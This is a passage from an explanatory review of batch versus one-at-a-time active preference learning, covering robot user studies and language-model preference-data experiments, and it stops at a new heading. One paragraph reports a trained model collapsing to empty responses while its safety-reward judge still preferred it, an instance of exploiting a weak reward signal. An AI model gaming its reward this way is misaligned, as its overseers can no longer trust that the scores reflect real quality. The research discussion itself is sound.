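Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the person's own expected uncertainty. For the identical pair, the score is 1 bit minus 1 bit, or zero.

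Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference. Fifteen people took part in simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 in a task with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. In each task they answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each acquisition function, without knowing which was which. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

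Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced more pairs that they couldn't tell apart in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). In those two tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour the robot learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The learner chose its questions from a pool of random pairs, so using a pool doesn't reliably exclude pairs that people can't tell apart.

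Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add this option to the logistic model with a setting δ for the smallest difference a person notices. With δ = 1, a simulated user answers "about equal" 46% of the time when two options are equally good and 4% of the time when their scores differ by 4. In simulations, the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. The option is easy to add to a batch, since someone who can't decide can say so and move on.

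### Are the questions in a batch easier?

A sequential learner uses each answer to choose more closely matched options for the next question, so its questions tend to get harder. In simulations in *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021), users became more likely to answer "I don't know" over a series of 20 questions chosen for information gain.

A batch should slow this down, because the learner chooses the later questions without knowing the earlier answers. The eight-value example gives the size of the effect in one simple case. The score difference between the two options is the distance from θ to the threshold, and averaging over the eight values gives:

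| Question | One at a time | Best batch of three |
|---|---|---|
| At c = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The average difference is twice as large in the batch, so the questions should be easier. They are easier because some thresholds turn out to be far from θ, which is also why the batch provides less information. A person might therefore find ten batched questions less tiring than ten sequential ones but have to answer more questions to provide the same information.

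A batch also lets the designer choose the order of the questions, whereas a sequential learner has to present them in the order it selects them. Under the usual answer model, the order within a batch doesn't affect the posterior, so an interface can group questions about the same kind of scene or put the easy ones first.

Studies of paid online work suggest that task order affects effort more clearly than quality. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people completed simple writing tasks faster after a task of the same type, and that order changed how mentally demanding they found complex tasks. In *Task Sequence Design*, Yin, Chen and Sun used sequences of three tasks and found that quality was similar whether a task followed an easier or a harder one. Neither study used preference comparisons or varied the batch size.

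### When is another question worth asking?

Bıyık and colleagues give each query Q a cost c(Q), which could stand for the time it takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret. The learner chooses the query with the highest value of

information gain − c(Q)

and stops when even the best query has a negative value. The designer has to express the cost in bits, which means deciding how much information justifies a minute of someone's time.

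The simulations used a cost designed to be lower when one feature differs much more than all the others between the two options, since such questions may be easier to interpret. After the cost was tuned on 100 simulated users, the stopping rule ended learning close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

Their proof that the rule is optimal relies on submodularity, which implies that several answers together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. So if no single question provides enough information to justify asking it, no set of questions does either.

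This argument is sound for questions that the learner fixes in advance, but it can fail when the learner chooses later questions after seeing earlier answers. Suppose the pool for the eight-value example contains only the thresholds 1/4 and 3/4, and each question carries a penalty of 0.82 bits. Either question provides 0.81 bits, so the learner stops under the rule. But if it asks at 3/4, it has a three in four chance of finding that θ is lower, in which case the question at 1/4 provides 0.92 bits. Asking at 3/4 first, and at 1/4 only if θ is lower, provides 1.5 bits on average for an average penalty of 1.44 bits, so the learner should have continued.

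With k questions committed at once, the rule remains safe in one direction. If no single question is worth its cost, no batch is. But a worthwhile first question doesn't justify the whole batch. With the full range of thresholds available and a cost of 0.6 bits per question:

| Questions | Information | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Best batch of three | 2 bits | 1.8 | 0.2 |
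| Three copies of the question at 1/2 | 1 bit | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Three, one at a time | 3 bits | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A learner that checks only the best single question would accept every row, including the copies. To apply the rule properly, it has to compare the effort of answering each added question with the information that question adds to the batch. Here the second question adds 0.5 bits, less than the 0.6 assigned to the effort of answering it, so the learner should ask one question and then update. The calculation leaves out the time spent waiting for updates, and reducing that wait is the main reason to use a batch.

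Committing to a batch also delays the decision to stop. If the right stopping point is equally likely to come after any of the ten questions in a batch, the person answers 4.5 unnecessary questions on average. The learner can avoid some of this work without a full update by reweighting its existing samples after each answer, which takes very little computing, and withdrawing any remaining question that is no longer worth the person's effort.

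### What does waiting do to people?

The clearest complaints about waiting come from Palan and colleagues. Fifteen people trained a real Fetch arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes for all 15.

Participants preferred the system with comparisons and thought its robot did the task better (p = 0.02 for both). But they didn't rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many found the demonstrations difficult. Several blamed the delay, and one wrote, "I wish it was faster to generate the preference [queries]". Another participant had trouble working out what the questions meant.

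These comments show that a 45-second wait annoys some people. Because everyone had the same delay, we can't tell how much it lowered the ease rating. The study also didn't measure whether the delay made answers less accurate. People might lose track of the task or look at their phones while they wait, but they might also benefit from the rest. In *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work*, Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) examine delay in paid online tasks, where people can turn to something else more easily than they can beside a robot.

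Batching doesn't always shorten the total wait. If the learner composes each query through a separate optimisation, as in Palan and colleagues' study, preparing five queries together takes almost as long as preparing them separately. The person has one long wait instead of five shorter ones, and can leave during it. Selecting batches from a pool also shortens the total wait.

### Who decides when to answer?

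A person can answer a batch of questions on their phone while riding a train. At the other extreme, some learners require an answer while the robot is moving.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) tested a car of this kind in a driving simulator. When the car comes up behind a slower vehicle, for example, it may ask whether the person would rather slow down or change lanes and overtake. The learner asks only if it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than a threshold. This resembles the stopping rule, but the learner measures a question's value by the expected improvement in driving instead of in bits, and if it doesn't ask now, it may still ask later.

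Twenty-two people used this method and two alternatives, for five drives each. One alternative asked whenever the value of the best action was highly uncertain, and the other asked at random moments.

| Method | Average number of questions | Repeated questions | "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | 8.2 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
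| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertainty method's questions repeated the previous one, so updating after every answer doesn't prevent repetition if the learner chooses its questions badly.

Myers and colleagues list the need for immediate answers as a limitation, especially in city driving. They suggest predicting useful questions several steps ahead to give people more time to answer. The learner would then have to choose questions before the car's exact situation is known, so it would lose some of the benefit of asking in the moment, much as a batch does.

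A batch lets the person answer at home, with time to replay both trajectories, but they aren't in the car while it brakes. The preference they express calmly at a screen may differ from the one they would have on the road. To compare the two preferences, a study would have to ask the same questions in both places.

### Do people tire or change their minds?

Long sessions can make answers worse because people get tired or learn how little attention they need to get through the task. They can also make answers better at first, as people get used to the format and work out what they want. These effects depend on how many questions people answer, so batching contributes indirectly because it tends to require more answers.

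Fatigue could slow learning a lot. If a tired person's consistency β falls from 1 to 0.5, they choose the better of two options that differ by two units 73% of the time instead of 88%. The first query to the hurried or cautious passenger then provides 0.16 bits instead of 0.47, so the learner needs about three answers to get the information one gave before. If the learner's model still sets β to 1, its estimates also become overconfident.

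People may tire as they answer more questions, a problem economists also face in choice experiments, where participants choose repeatedly between described products or policies. Researchers can look for fatigue by estimating β separately for early and late answers. But in a sequential learner's data, a fall in accuracy isn't enough to show fatigue, because the questions also become harder. Repeating some early questions near the end would help separate the two effects, provided people don't remember their earlier choices.

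To separate the effect of grouping questions from the effect of their number, a study could give two sets of people the same 40 questions in the same order. One set would pause briefly after every question, and the other would pause for longer after every ten. The ten-person study of driving and tossing had no such comparison group.

Preferences can also change during a session. In one of Habibian and colleagues' studies, one of the ten participants changed theirs several times, so it was unclear when the robot had finished learning. Laboratory studies may underestimate how often this happens. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features beforehand, Myers and colleagues asked for consistent preferences, and *Asking Smarter Questions* gave everyone the same four objectives.

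Drift in the person's preferences is a problem for both ways of asking, because the usual update treats every answer as evidence about the same fixed weights. If a passenger gives four answers that favor speed and then becomes cautious, it takes four equally informative answers that favor caution just to bring the learner back to a 50% probability for each preference.

A sequential learner may take longer to detect the change. After two hurried answers, the same question has an information gain of only 0.04 bits, so the learner will probably ask about something else. If a batch contains several questions about this trade-off, the person still answers them all. The redundancy that wastes answers when preferences are stable could therefore reveal a change. A sequential learner could also detect one by occasionally repeating an old question, but repeated questions usually score low on ordinary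 information gain.

### Can the person see what the robot has learned?

People also use the questions to judge what the robot knows. In an example from Habibian and colleagues, a robot already knows how to stack dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. Someone who sees this question may conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

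Habibian and colleagues add a second term to information gain. This term rewards questions that help the person infer what the robot has learned. They assume that people expect the two options to differ in the features the robot is unsure about and match in the features it is sure about. In an online survey of 50 people, participants correctly identified which features the robot was unsure about when the questions were designed only to reveal what it had learned (p < 0.001).

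They then compared the combined score with information gain alone in two in-person studies of ten people each. In the first, a robot arm asked eight questions in each of three tasks. Participants found the combined method's questions easier and more revealing (p < 0.01), but saw no significant difference in the behaviour the robot learned.

In the second study, participants taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop after any question, up to a maximum of 12. The robot typically had enough information after two to four questions. When it chose questions by information gain alone, participants weren't confident that it had learned, and they answered all 12. They stopped after about six when it used the combined score. Changing the questions roughly halved the number of answers people gave, a larger effect than many improvements in query selection can offer.

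The robot in these studies asked one question at a time, but the results suggest that batches would make its progress harder to see. Within a batch, the robot doesn't respond to the person's latest answers. Someone who has clearly preferred the low path in three questions may get a fourth about height and think the robot isn't learning. Even if four answers are enough, the person can't tell, because the robot hasn't used any of them yet. With batches of ten, their first chance to see an improvement would come six to eight questions after the robot had enough answers.

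A batch can still show what the robot had learned by the start of the round. In Habibian and colleagues' simulations, the last three questions were enough for users to work out what the robot had learned, but one was not. Their model assumes that what the robot has learned stays constant over those questions, which is exactly true within a batch. A batch of three or more revealing questions could therefore show clearly what the robot had learned, although this would be out of date by the end of the batch. Between batches, the robot could also show the best behaviour it has learned so far and ask whether to continue.

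Another approach is to tell people what the robot is unsure about. In the *Asking Smarter Questions* user study, 12 people compared ways for a robot to carry a mug of coffee. Each person tried four versions of the system, with and without a starting estimate that concentrated the robot's uncertainty on a poorly taught feature, and with and without an explanation that named this feature. Each version asked ten questions in each of two tasks, and the robot updated its estimate after every answer.

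The explanation and the better starting estimate each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). The explanation, which told people what to look for, also reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002 for both). The starting estimate made the questions better targeted but had no measurable effect on workload (p = 0.985).

Participants disagreed about having their attention directed to a particular feature. One found it "definitely easier" to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure about. Another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and a third liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. The two versions with explanations had better average rankings, but the differences among the four versions weren't statistically significant (p = 0.231).

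The participants who wanted to balance features had a good reason. If people look only at the mug's distance from a laptop, their answers can show that farther is better, but not how much height they would give up for more distance. In the accompanying simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined as the robot kept directing attention to that feature alone.

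In the study, people received one explanation of the robot's uncertainty before each set of ten questions, so the same format would work for a batch. But the explanation would describe the uncertainty at the start, and in a long batch people might keep concentrating on a feature that their first few answers had already settled.

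## Does frequent updating pay when training language models?

Developers of language models collect tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons and rarely update after each one, partly because of the size of the networks and partly because of the way people supply the answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* treats one-at-a-time selection as a special case of batch selection and calls batches more realistic for large-scale labelling.

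### Why not update after every answer?

The simplest way to update is to retrain the reward model from scratch on all the answers so far. Later trainings take longer because they include all the earlier answers. With N answers in batches of k, the computer processes about N²/2k answers in total. For 200,000 answers:

| Retrain after every | Number of trainings | Total work, compared with training once |
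|---|---|---|
| 200,000 answers | 1 | 1 |
| 25,600 answers | 8 | 4.6 |
| 64 answers | 3,125 | about 1,560 |
| 1 answer | 200,000 | about 100,000 |

A developer can avoid most of this work by adjusting the existing network on the new answers alone. But annotators working in parallel are still an obstacle. Suppose 64 people work at the same time and each takes a minute per comparison. An answer then arrives about once a second, while the other 63 people are already looking at questions that the learner chose earlier. If the learner chose every question using all the earlier answers, only one person could work at a time.

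Annotators also differ. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator their own consistency β, so the value of an answer depends on who gives it. When two responses have equal scores, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much Fisher information as one with β = 1. But if the scores differ by 2, the less consistent annotator provides about 50% more, because the more consistent annotator's answer is easier to predict. Some methods therefore choose the question and the annotator together. Updating on one answer at a time would also move the model towards one person's taste at each step, whereas a batch averages over several people.

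### Four ways to use the answers

The most detailed test of frequent updating comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Each prompt led to one comparison between two responses. They compared four methods:

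| Method | Source of the responses | When the models change | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the answers | Random |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | Retrained from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 (25,600 answers) | Random |
| Online | The current model | Adjusted after every 64 answers | Two at random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current model | Adjusted after every 64 answers | The pair from 16 responses on which an ensemble disagrees most |

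A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, answered the questions in place of people. It scored both responses, and a random draw from the Bradley–Terry probabilities decided the choice, so the simulated annotator sometimes made mistakes when the scores were close.

The fourth method requires an estimate of where the reward model is uncertain. Drawing posterior samples for billions of parameters is impractical, so the researchers attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the language model. The networks train on the same answers but start from different random weights. Each also includes a second random network that stays fixed during training, which helps keep the ensemble varied. The networks' predictions should be similar where the answers have settled a question, but can differ widely elsewhere. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number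 of parameters.

For each of the 120 possible pairs among 16 responses, each network predicts the probability that the first response wins. The learner selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across the networks. This variance behaves much like information gain. If the hurried and cautious passengers were an ensemble of two, the variance would be 0.145 for the query with ψ = (2, −2), 0.0025 for ψ = (0.2, −0.2) and zero for ψ = (2, 2). Information gain ranks the three queries in the same order, and its values have almost the same proportions.

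In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions have the lowest variance for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They have the highest variance for "positive" and "Neutral.", where the annotator's choice shows which reading they prefer.

The learner scores the pairs for each prompt separately and never checks whether two questions in a batch of 64 overlap. An ensemble of 100 networks is also too small for that check because it can represent at most 6.6 bits of uncertainty. The prompts arrive in random order, which provides some variety.

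With fewer than 20,000 answers and only about 300 updates, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000 answers. The win rate is the probability that the simulated annotator prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

### What produced the tenfold saving?

From the first method to the last, the responses become fresher, the updates become more frequent, and the learner chooses pairs better. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring very large gains, but they give a figure only for the two combined.

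In the robot experiments, the pool of trajectories stayed the same throughout learning, so there were no newer ones to compare. A language model, however, generates the responses being compared. As it improves, its responses become less like those of the starting model, and a reward model trained only on the old responses has to score text unlike its training data. Fresh comparisons test the reward model on the language model's current responses.

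The first three methods pick pairs at random, so updating cannot improve the choice of pairs from a given set of responses. In these methods, frequent updates can help only by producing responses from a more recent model and by changing how training proceeds. In the fourth method, they also keep the ensemble current, which was the benefit of one-at-a-time selection in the robot experiments.

The offline and periodic methods differ mainly in how fresh the responses are, which makes them a cleaner comparison than periodic and online. Going from periodic to online changes several things at once. The models learn incrementally instead of starting again, and the language model also trains on the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest among the 16.

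The online method also includes a safeguard against collapse. Earlier online algorithms improved for a number of batches and then deteriorated sharply. The signal for training the language model on a response is the predicted probability that it beats the other response, minus one half, so the signals for the two responses in a pair cancel. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to each signal, which gives every sampled response a slight push upwards. This prevented the collapse and gave better results than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model. The gain from frequent updating therefore depends on solving a stability problem that the offline method avoids.

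The last step, from random to informative pairs, comes closest to a fair test of active selection. The information-directed method also uses a more complex network to estimate the reward, but the researchers found that this network did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues in which uncertainty-guided selection significantly improved reward models. The language model never changed in that study, so fresher responses cannot have caused the improvement.

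None of the four methods keeps the responses fresh while updating the ensemble only every 400 batches, a test that could have separated the remaining causes. If performance had barely changed, up-to-date uncertainty estimates would have been less important than up-to-date responses.

The four methods also don't show whether 64 is a good batch size, because they compare updating every 64 answers with updating every 25,600, but not with updating every eight or after each one. There is little geometric reason to expect a large loss at 64. With 4,096 features, a batch of 64 can provide at most 64 bits, one per answer, while a batch of 25,600 can provide at most about 16,000. These limits may be too high, because real preferences may depend mostly on a few traits such as length and accuracy, which would make the useful number of dimensions much smaller.

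### How firm is the thousandfold projection?

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million answers with their method would match a billion collected offline. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n answers:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, and b determines how quickly the win rate approaches 1. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline answers needed to match a given number of online ones. This number grows as a power of the online number, and the exponent is the ratio of the two values of b.

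The tenfold gain, with about 20,000 online answers matching 200,000 offline ones, was measured, though with a simulated annotator. The thousandfold gain, with a million matching a billion, is a projection that assumes both curves keep their shape far beyond the data. It also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of prompts available for training. Together, the two comparisons imply that the number of offline answers needed grows as the number of online answers raised to a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, a million online answers would match about 230 million offline ones, a 230-fold gain.

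### Which questions teach a reward model most?

The ensemble method selects comparisons where its models disagree about the answer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues for a slightly different target. If the aim is to predict which response people prefer in every pair of a fixed pool, the learner needs only the sign of each score difference w·ψ.

For each pair, the learner calculates a confidence interval for w·ψ. If the estimate is 3 and the interval runs from 1 to 5, the learner is unsure of the size but can already predict the answer. If the estimate is 0.3 and the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.1, the interval is narrower but includes zero, so the preference is still in doubt. A rule that targets the widest interval asks about the first pair. The paper's greedy algorithm scores each pair by

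remaining uncertainty = D − |ŵ·ψ|

where D is half the width of the interval and ŵ is the current estimate of the weights. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the learner asks about the second. A pair of identical responses scores zero, because both D and the score difference vanish when ψ is zero. The rule therefore favours near-ties between responses that differ.

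A constructed example shows how many answers this can save. There are d pairs, each testing one feature, and the true weights are all 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule designed to estimate all the weights equally well needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it asks about every pair as many times as the last one requires. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. If all the pairs were equally close, the two rules would need about the same number.

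The paper's main guarantee covers a second algorithm, which works in rounds and drops a pair once its sign is clear. With high probability, it predicts the preferred response correctly in every pair. The leading term in the number of answers it needs is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ of max over ψ of [ψᵀH(λ)⁻¹ψ / (w·ψ)²]

Here λ is the share of questions that goes to each pair, and H(λ) is the Fisher information from that mix. The fraction compares the learner's uncertainty about a pair with the size of its true score difference. The learner looks for the mix that does best on the hardest pair.

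This leading term is close to the smallest that any equally reliable method could achieve. It is larger by a factor of about 1.2 if no score difference exceeds 2, and about 7 if the largest is 4. However, the guarantee requires the algorithm to ask all its questions again after choosing them, because the confidence interval is valid only for questions chosen without looking at the answers.

The goal is also stricter than a developer usually needs. For the same uncertainty, a pair with a score difference of 0.01 counts 10,000 times as much in ρ* as a pair with a difference of 1. Yet misjudging two almost equally good responses does little harm to a language model. The paper reports that its algorithms consistently beat existing methods on real preference datasets and synthetic data, including in tests where the reward model picked the best of several responses. But the paper calls it an "open"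 question how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

### Which pairs train a language model best?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of learning on the same data. The system takes 64 prompts at a time from a set of about 60,000. Thirty language models, from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt. An ensemble predicts the quality of each response and its own uncertainty, a selection rule picks two responses per prompt, and a judge decides which is better. The ensemble then trains on a sample of all the judge's decisions so far before the next batch.

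The judge was another language model, Qwen 3 235B, which rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. On a separate benchmark, its preferences agreed with people's 62.7% of the time.

Because the thirty models never change, the results don't reflect any benefit from fresher responses. The researchers also wait until the dataset is complete to train the model they evaluate, so the updates help only by improving the choice of pairs. They use batches of 64 prompts in every experiment, so they too leave the effect of batch size untested.

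They used each finished dataset in two ways. One was to train a reward model and measure how well it predicted preferences on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. They then tested the language model on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, with benchmark scores running from 0 to 1:

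| Selection rule | Pairs it favours | Average rating of preferred and rejected response | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 4.5 and 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Least certain outcome | 3.7 and 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two probably excellent responses | 4.9 and 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | Two probably excellent responses | 4.9 and 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
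| DRTS | One probably excellent, one probably poor | 4.8 and 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 4.7 and 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a plausible quality for each response from the ensemble's range and picks the response with the highest. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB uses the most optimistic estimate of the quality gap between two responses instead of a random draw.

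With these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better language model than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the older UltraFeedback procedure, or by the three other active rules. The claim that one-sixth of the data can be enough rests on this result. Scores changed much more on AlpacaEval 2 than on the other three tests, so it dominates the average. Without it, DRTS still improved scores by 0.083 on average, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

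The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. The reward-model advantage in the table may also be unreliable. When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, the reward-model gains averaged 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main comparison. The settings may have differed between the two experiments, so this doesn't prove that the advantage was luck. The language model's gains held up better, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

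### Why can informative questions make poor training examples?

InfoMax selects the pairs whose outcome is least certain, which is close to the right criterion for learning a reward function. It produced a slightly better reward model than random selection, though the researchers judged the difference too small to be significant. But it produced a worse language model.

The ratings suggest why. Large recent models nearly always write good responses, so the ensemble soon has little uncertainty about them. Small, older models are erratic, so InfoMax often chose their responses. The preferred responses in its pairs had an average rating of only 3.7, and DPO trained the language model to write more like them. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB instead compared two excellent responses, so DPO made one of them less probable although little was wrong with it.

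A reward learner gains little from comparing an excellent response with a poor one if it can already predict which is better, but the pair clearly shows the language model what to do and what to avoid. When the answer is that predictable, a judge may not be needed. A rule called DeltaQwen uses none. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and labels the larger model's response as better. It did best of all the rules tested for DPO, with an improvement of 0.137, but lost much of its advantage with two other training algorithms. Its reward model was the worst, at 0.100.

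This suggests using different pairs to train the reward model and the language model, as Asghari and colleagues do. Their learner asks about the pair with the most disagreement and updates the reward model on the answer. It then trains the language model on that pair and on others from the same prompts, including the responses that the updated reward model ranks highest and lowest. Nobody has to label these extra pairs, so the annotator's effort goes into uncertain questions while the language model still trains on clear contrasts. DPO on labelled pairs alone has to use the same pairs for both purposes.

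### When does random selection do just as well?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The researchers trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters by online DPO, in which the current model writes the responses and learns from the preferred ones as it goes. Each run had 625 training steps in batches of 64. The data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and the judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small reward model, to GPT-5.

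Active preference learning selects comparisons in two stages. It first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's responses are least predictable. For these prompts, it then selects the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO assigns to a response based on how much more probable it has become since training began.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of judge, model and dataset, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5 as judge, for example, the model trained on random pairs beat the starting model 54.7% of the time, while the model trained on actively chosen pairs beat it 49.0% of the time. The researchers' summary, "negligible improvement", overstates the active rule's performance in cases like this.

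The researchers also checked whether the models kept their general abilities, using seven standard benchmarks. Win rates were unreliable. When Gemma-2B trained against a safety reward model called Beaver, its responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred the model to its starting version more than 70% of the time.

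Active selection seemed to protect against such collapses in some settings. On harmlessness with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on the benchmarks with random selection but nothing with active selection. The evidence is thin, because the random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three seeds, about what one collapsed run would produce. The pattern reversed on the general-instruction data with DeBERTa as judge, where Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

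One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection (181 seconds compared with 9). The extra time went into generating a larger pool of candidates and scoring them.

### Why do the three studies disagree?

The studies tested different rules on different pools, and they did not measure success in the same way.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
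|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | The current model | Thirty fixed models | The current model |
| Basis for choosing pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Several rules based on an ensemble | Unpredictable responses, then the trained model's own reward gap |
| Size of training data | Up to 200,000 prompts | About 60,000 prompts in the main test | 10,000 examples per dataset |
| Measure of success | Win rate according to the simulated annotator | Separate benchmarks | Win rate according to the training judge, and separate benchmarks |
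| Best active rule compared with random | Better | Better | About the same or worse |

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs of the current model's responses are already such good training data that it is hard to choose better ones. This may be true in their set-up, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind learner also drew its responses from the current model and still gained from choosing among them.

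A more likely cause is the way the rules measure uncertainty. High entropy shows that a model could respond to a prompt in many ways, as it could to a request for a poem, but not that the learner is unsure which response people would prefer. Scoring queries only by how unpredictable their answers are is the same kind of mistake.

The second stage of the rule also has a problem. Implicit reward depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, so at the first step every response has an implicit reward of zero and the gaps contain no information. Later, a large gap means the model already strongly favours one response. The DPO update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the gap in favour of the response the judge prefers. This factor is 0.5 when m = 0 but only 0.12 when m = 2. A pair with a large gap therefore changes the model very little if the judge agrees with the model.

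DRTS and DeltaUCB also select pairs with large gaps, but they take the gaps from a separate ensemble. The language model in training has not yet learned to separate those pairs, so it can still learn from them. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by running online DPO twice on the same responses, once with gaps from the model itself and once with gaps from a separate ensemble.

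The variety of the pool probably also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the 15 largest of their 30 models, the results were much worse. A pool of the five largest and five smallest did nearly as well as all 30. A selection rule can find a large difference in quality only if the pool contains one, and sixteen responses from a single model may all be about equally good.

The two later studies do agree that active selection isn't an advantage in itself. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, three of the five active rules that asked for one comparison per prompt produced worse language models than random selection did. A rule designed for one purpose can do worse than random selection when used for another.

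The measures of success differ in reliability. The DeepMind result is measured by win rates from the same simulated annotator that supplied the training answers, and the empty responses from Gemma-2B show how misleading such a measure can be. The DeepMind simulator is a much larger model than Beaver and may be harder to exploit, but agreement with it is still weaker evidence than improvement on separate benchmarks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports such improvement, but only from choosing pairs better, not from fresher responses.

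The twentyfold increase in computing time isn't inherent to active selection either. In the DeepMind experiment, the online method with random pairs already generated 16 responses per prompt, so choosing among them required only the small ensemble. Even the 172 extra seconds per cycle in the study by Oh and colleagues could be worthwhile if people supplied the answers. If a cycle collected 64 answers at a minute each, the added time would equal the time needed for about three answers. A rule that reduced the number of answers by more than about 5% would then save time overall, even counting a second of computing the same as a second of a person's work.

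## How many updates are enough, and how large should a batch be?

A designer can update after every answer, once at the end, or on any schedule in between. Theoretical results for several settings show that the number of updates only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of questions, or a small power of it.

### Letting the learner close the batch

To avoid the losses from fixed-size batches, Esfandiari and colleagues use a learner that builds a batch one query at a time and checks after each addition whether to continue. The check uses a ratio that they call the information gap:

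information gap = max over q of E[g(q, y)] / E[max over q of g(q, y)]

As in the inequality between batch and sequential learners, the ratio's numerator is the value of the best query now, and its denominator is the value of the best query after waiting for the answers y. A ratio of 1 means waiting has no benefit. Once the ratio falls below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the designer sets, the learner stops adding to the batch and asks its questions.

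In the eight-value example, the ratio drops to 0.5 once the query at c = 1/2 is in the batch, because the next query gives half a bit on average if asked before that answer arrives and a full bit if asked after. The learner therefore asks one question at a time. When there are two features, every direction of w is equally likely and the answers contain no errors, it asks two at a time, one about the sign of each weight. The ratio stays at 1 until both queries are in the batch, then falls to 0.5.

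Suppose the learner chooses m queries from a pool of n. If the objective is adaptive submodular, as the total probability of the eliminated candidates is, this rule achieves nearly 63% of the value of the best fully sequential plan, using on the order of log n × log m rounds. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a constant fraction of that value if its number of rounds grows more slowly than log n. For a learner that has to reach a set goal, a variant of the rule raises the guaranteed limit on the number of queries by a factor of only about 1/(1 − ε), which is an 11% increase when ε is 0.1.

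These results describe how the number of rounds grows, and their constants are very large. For 100 queries from a pool of 500,000, with ε = 0.1, the formula in the proof allows more than 50,000 rounds, so it doesn't rule out an update after every answer. The paper is purely theoretical, and the rule may do much better in practice than its proof guarantees. Applying the rule to long batches also takes a lot of computation, because with ten answers pending, the learner has to find the best next query for each of 1,024 possible answer patterns.

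### A million comparisons in a few rounds

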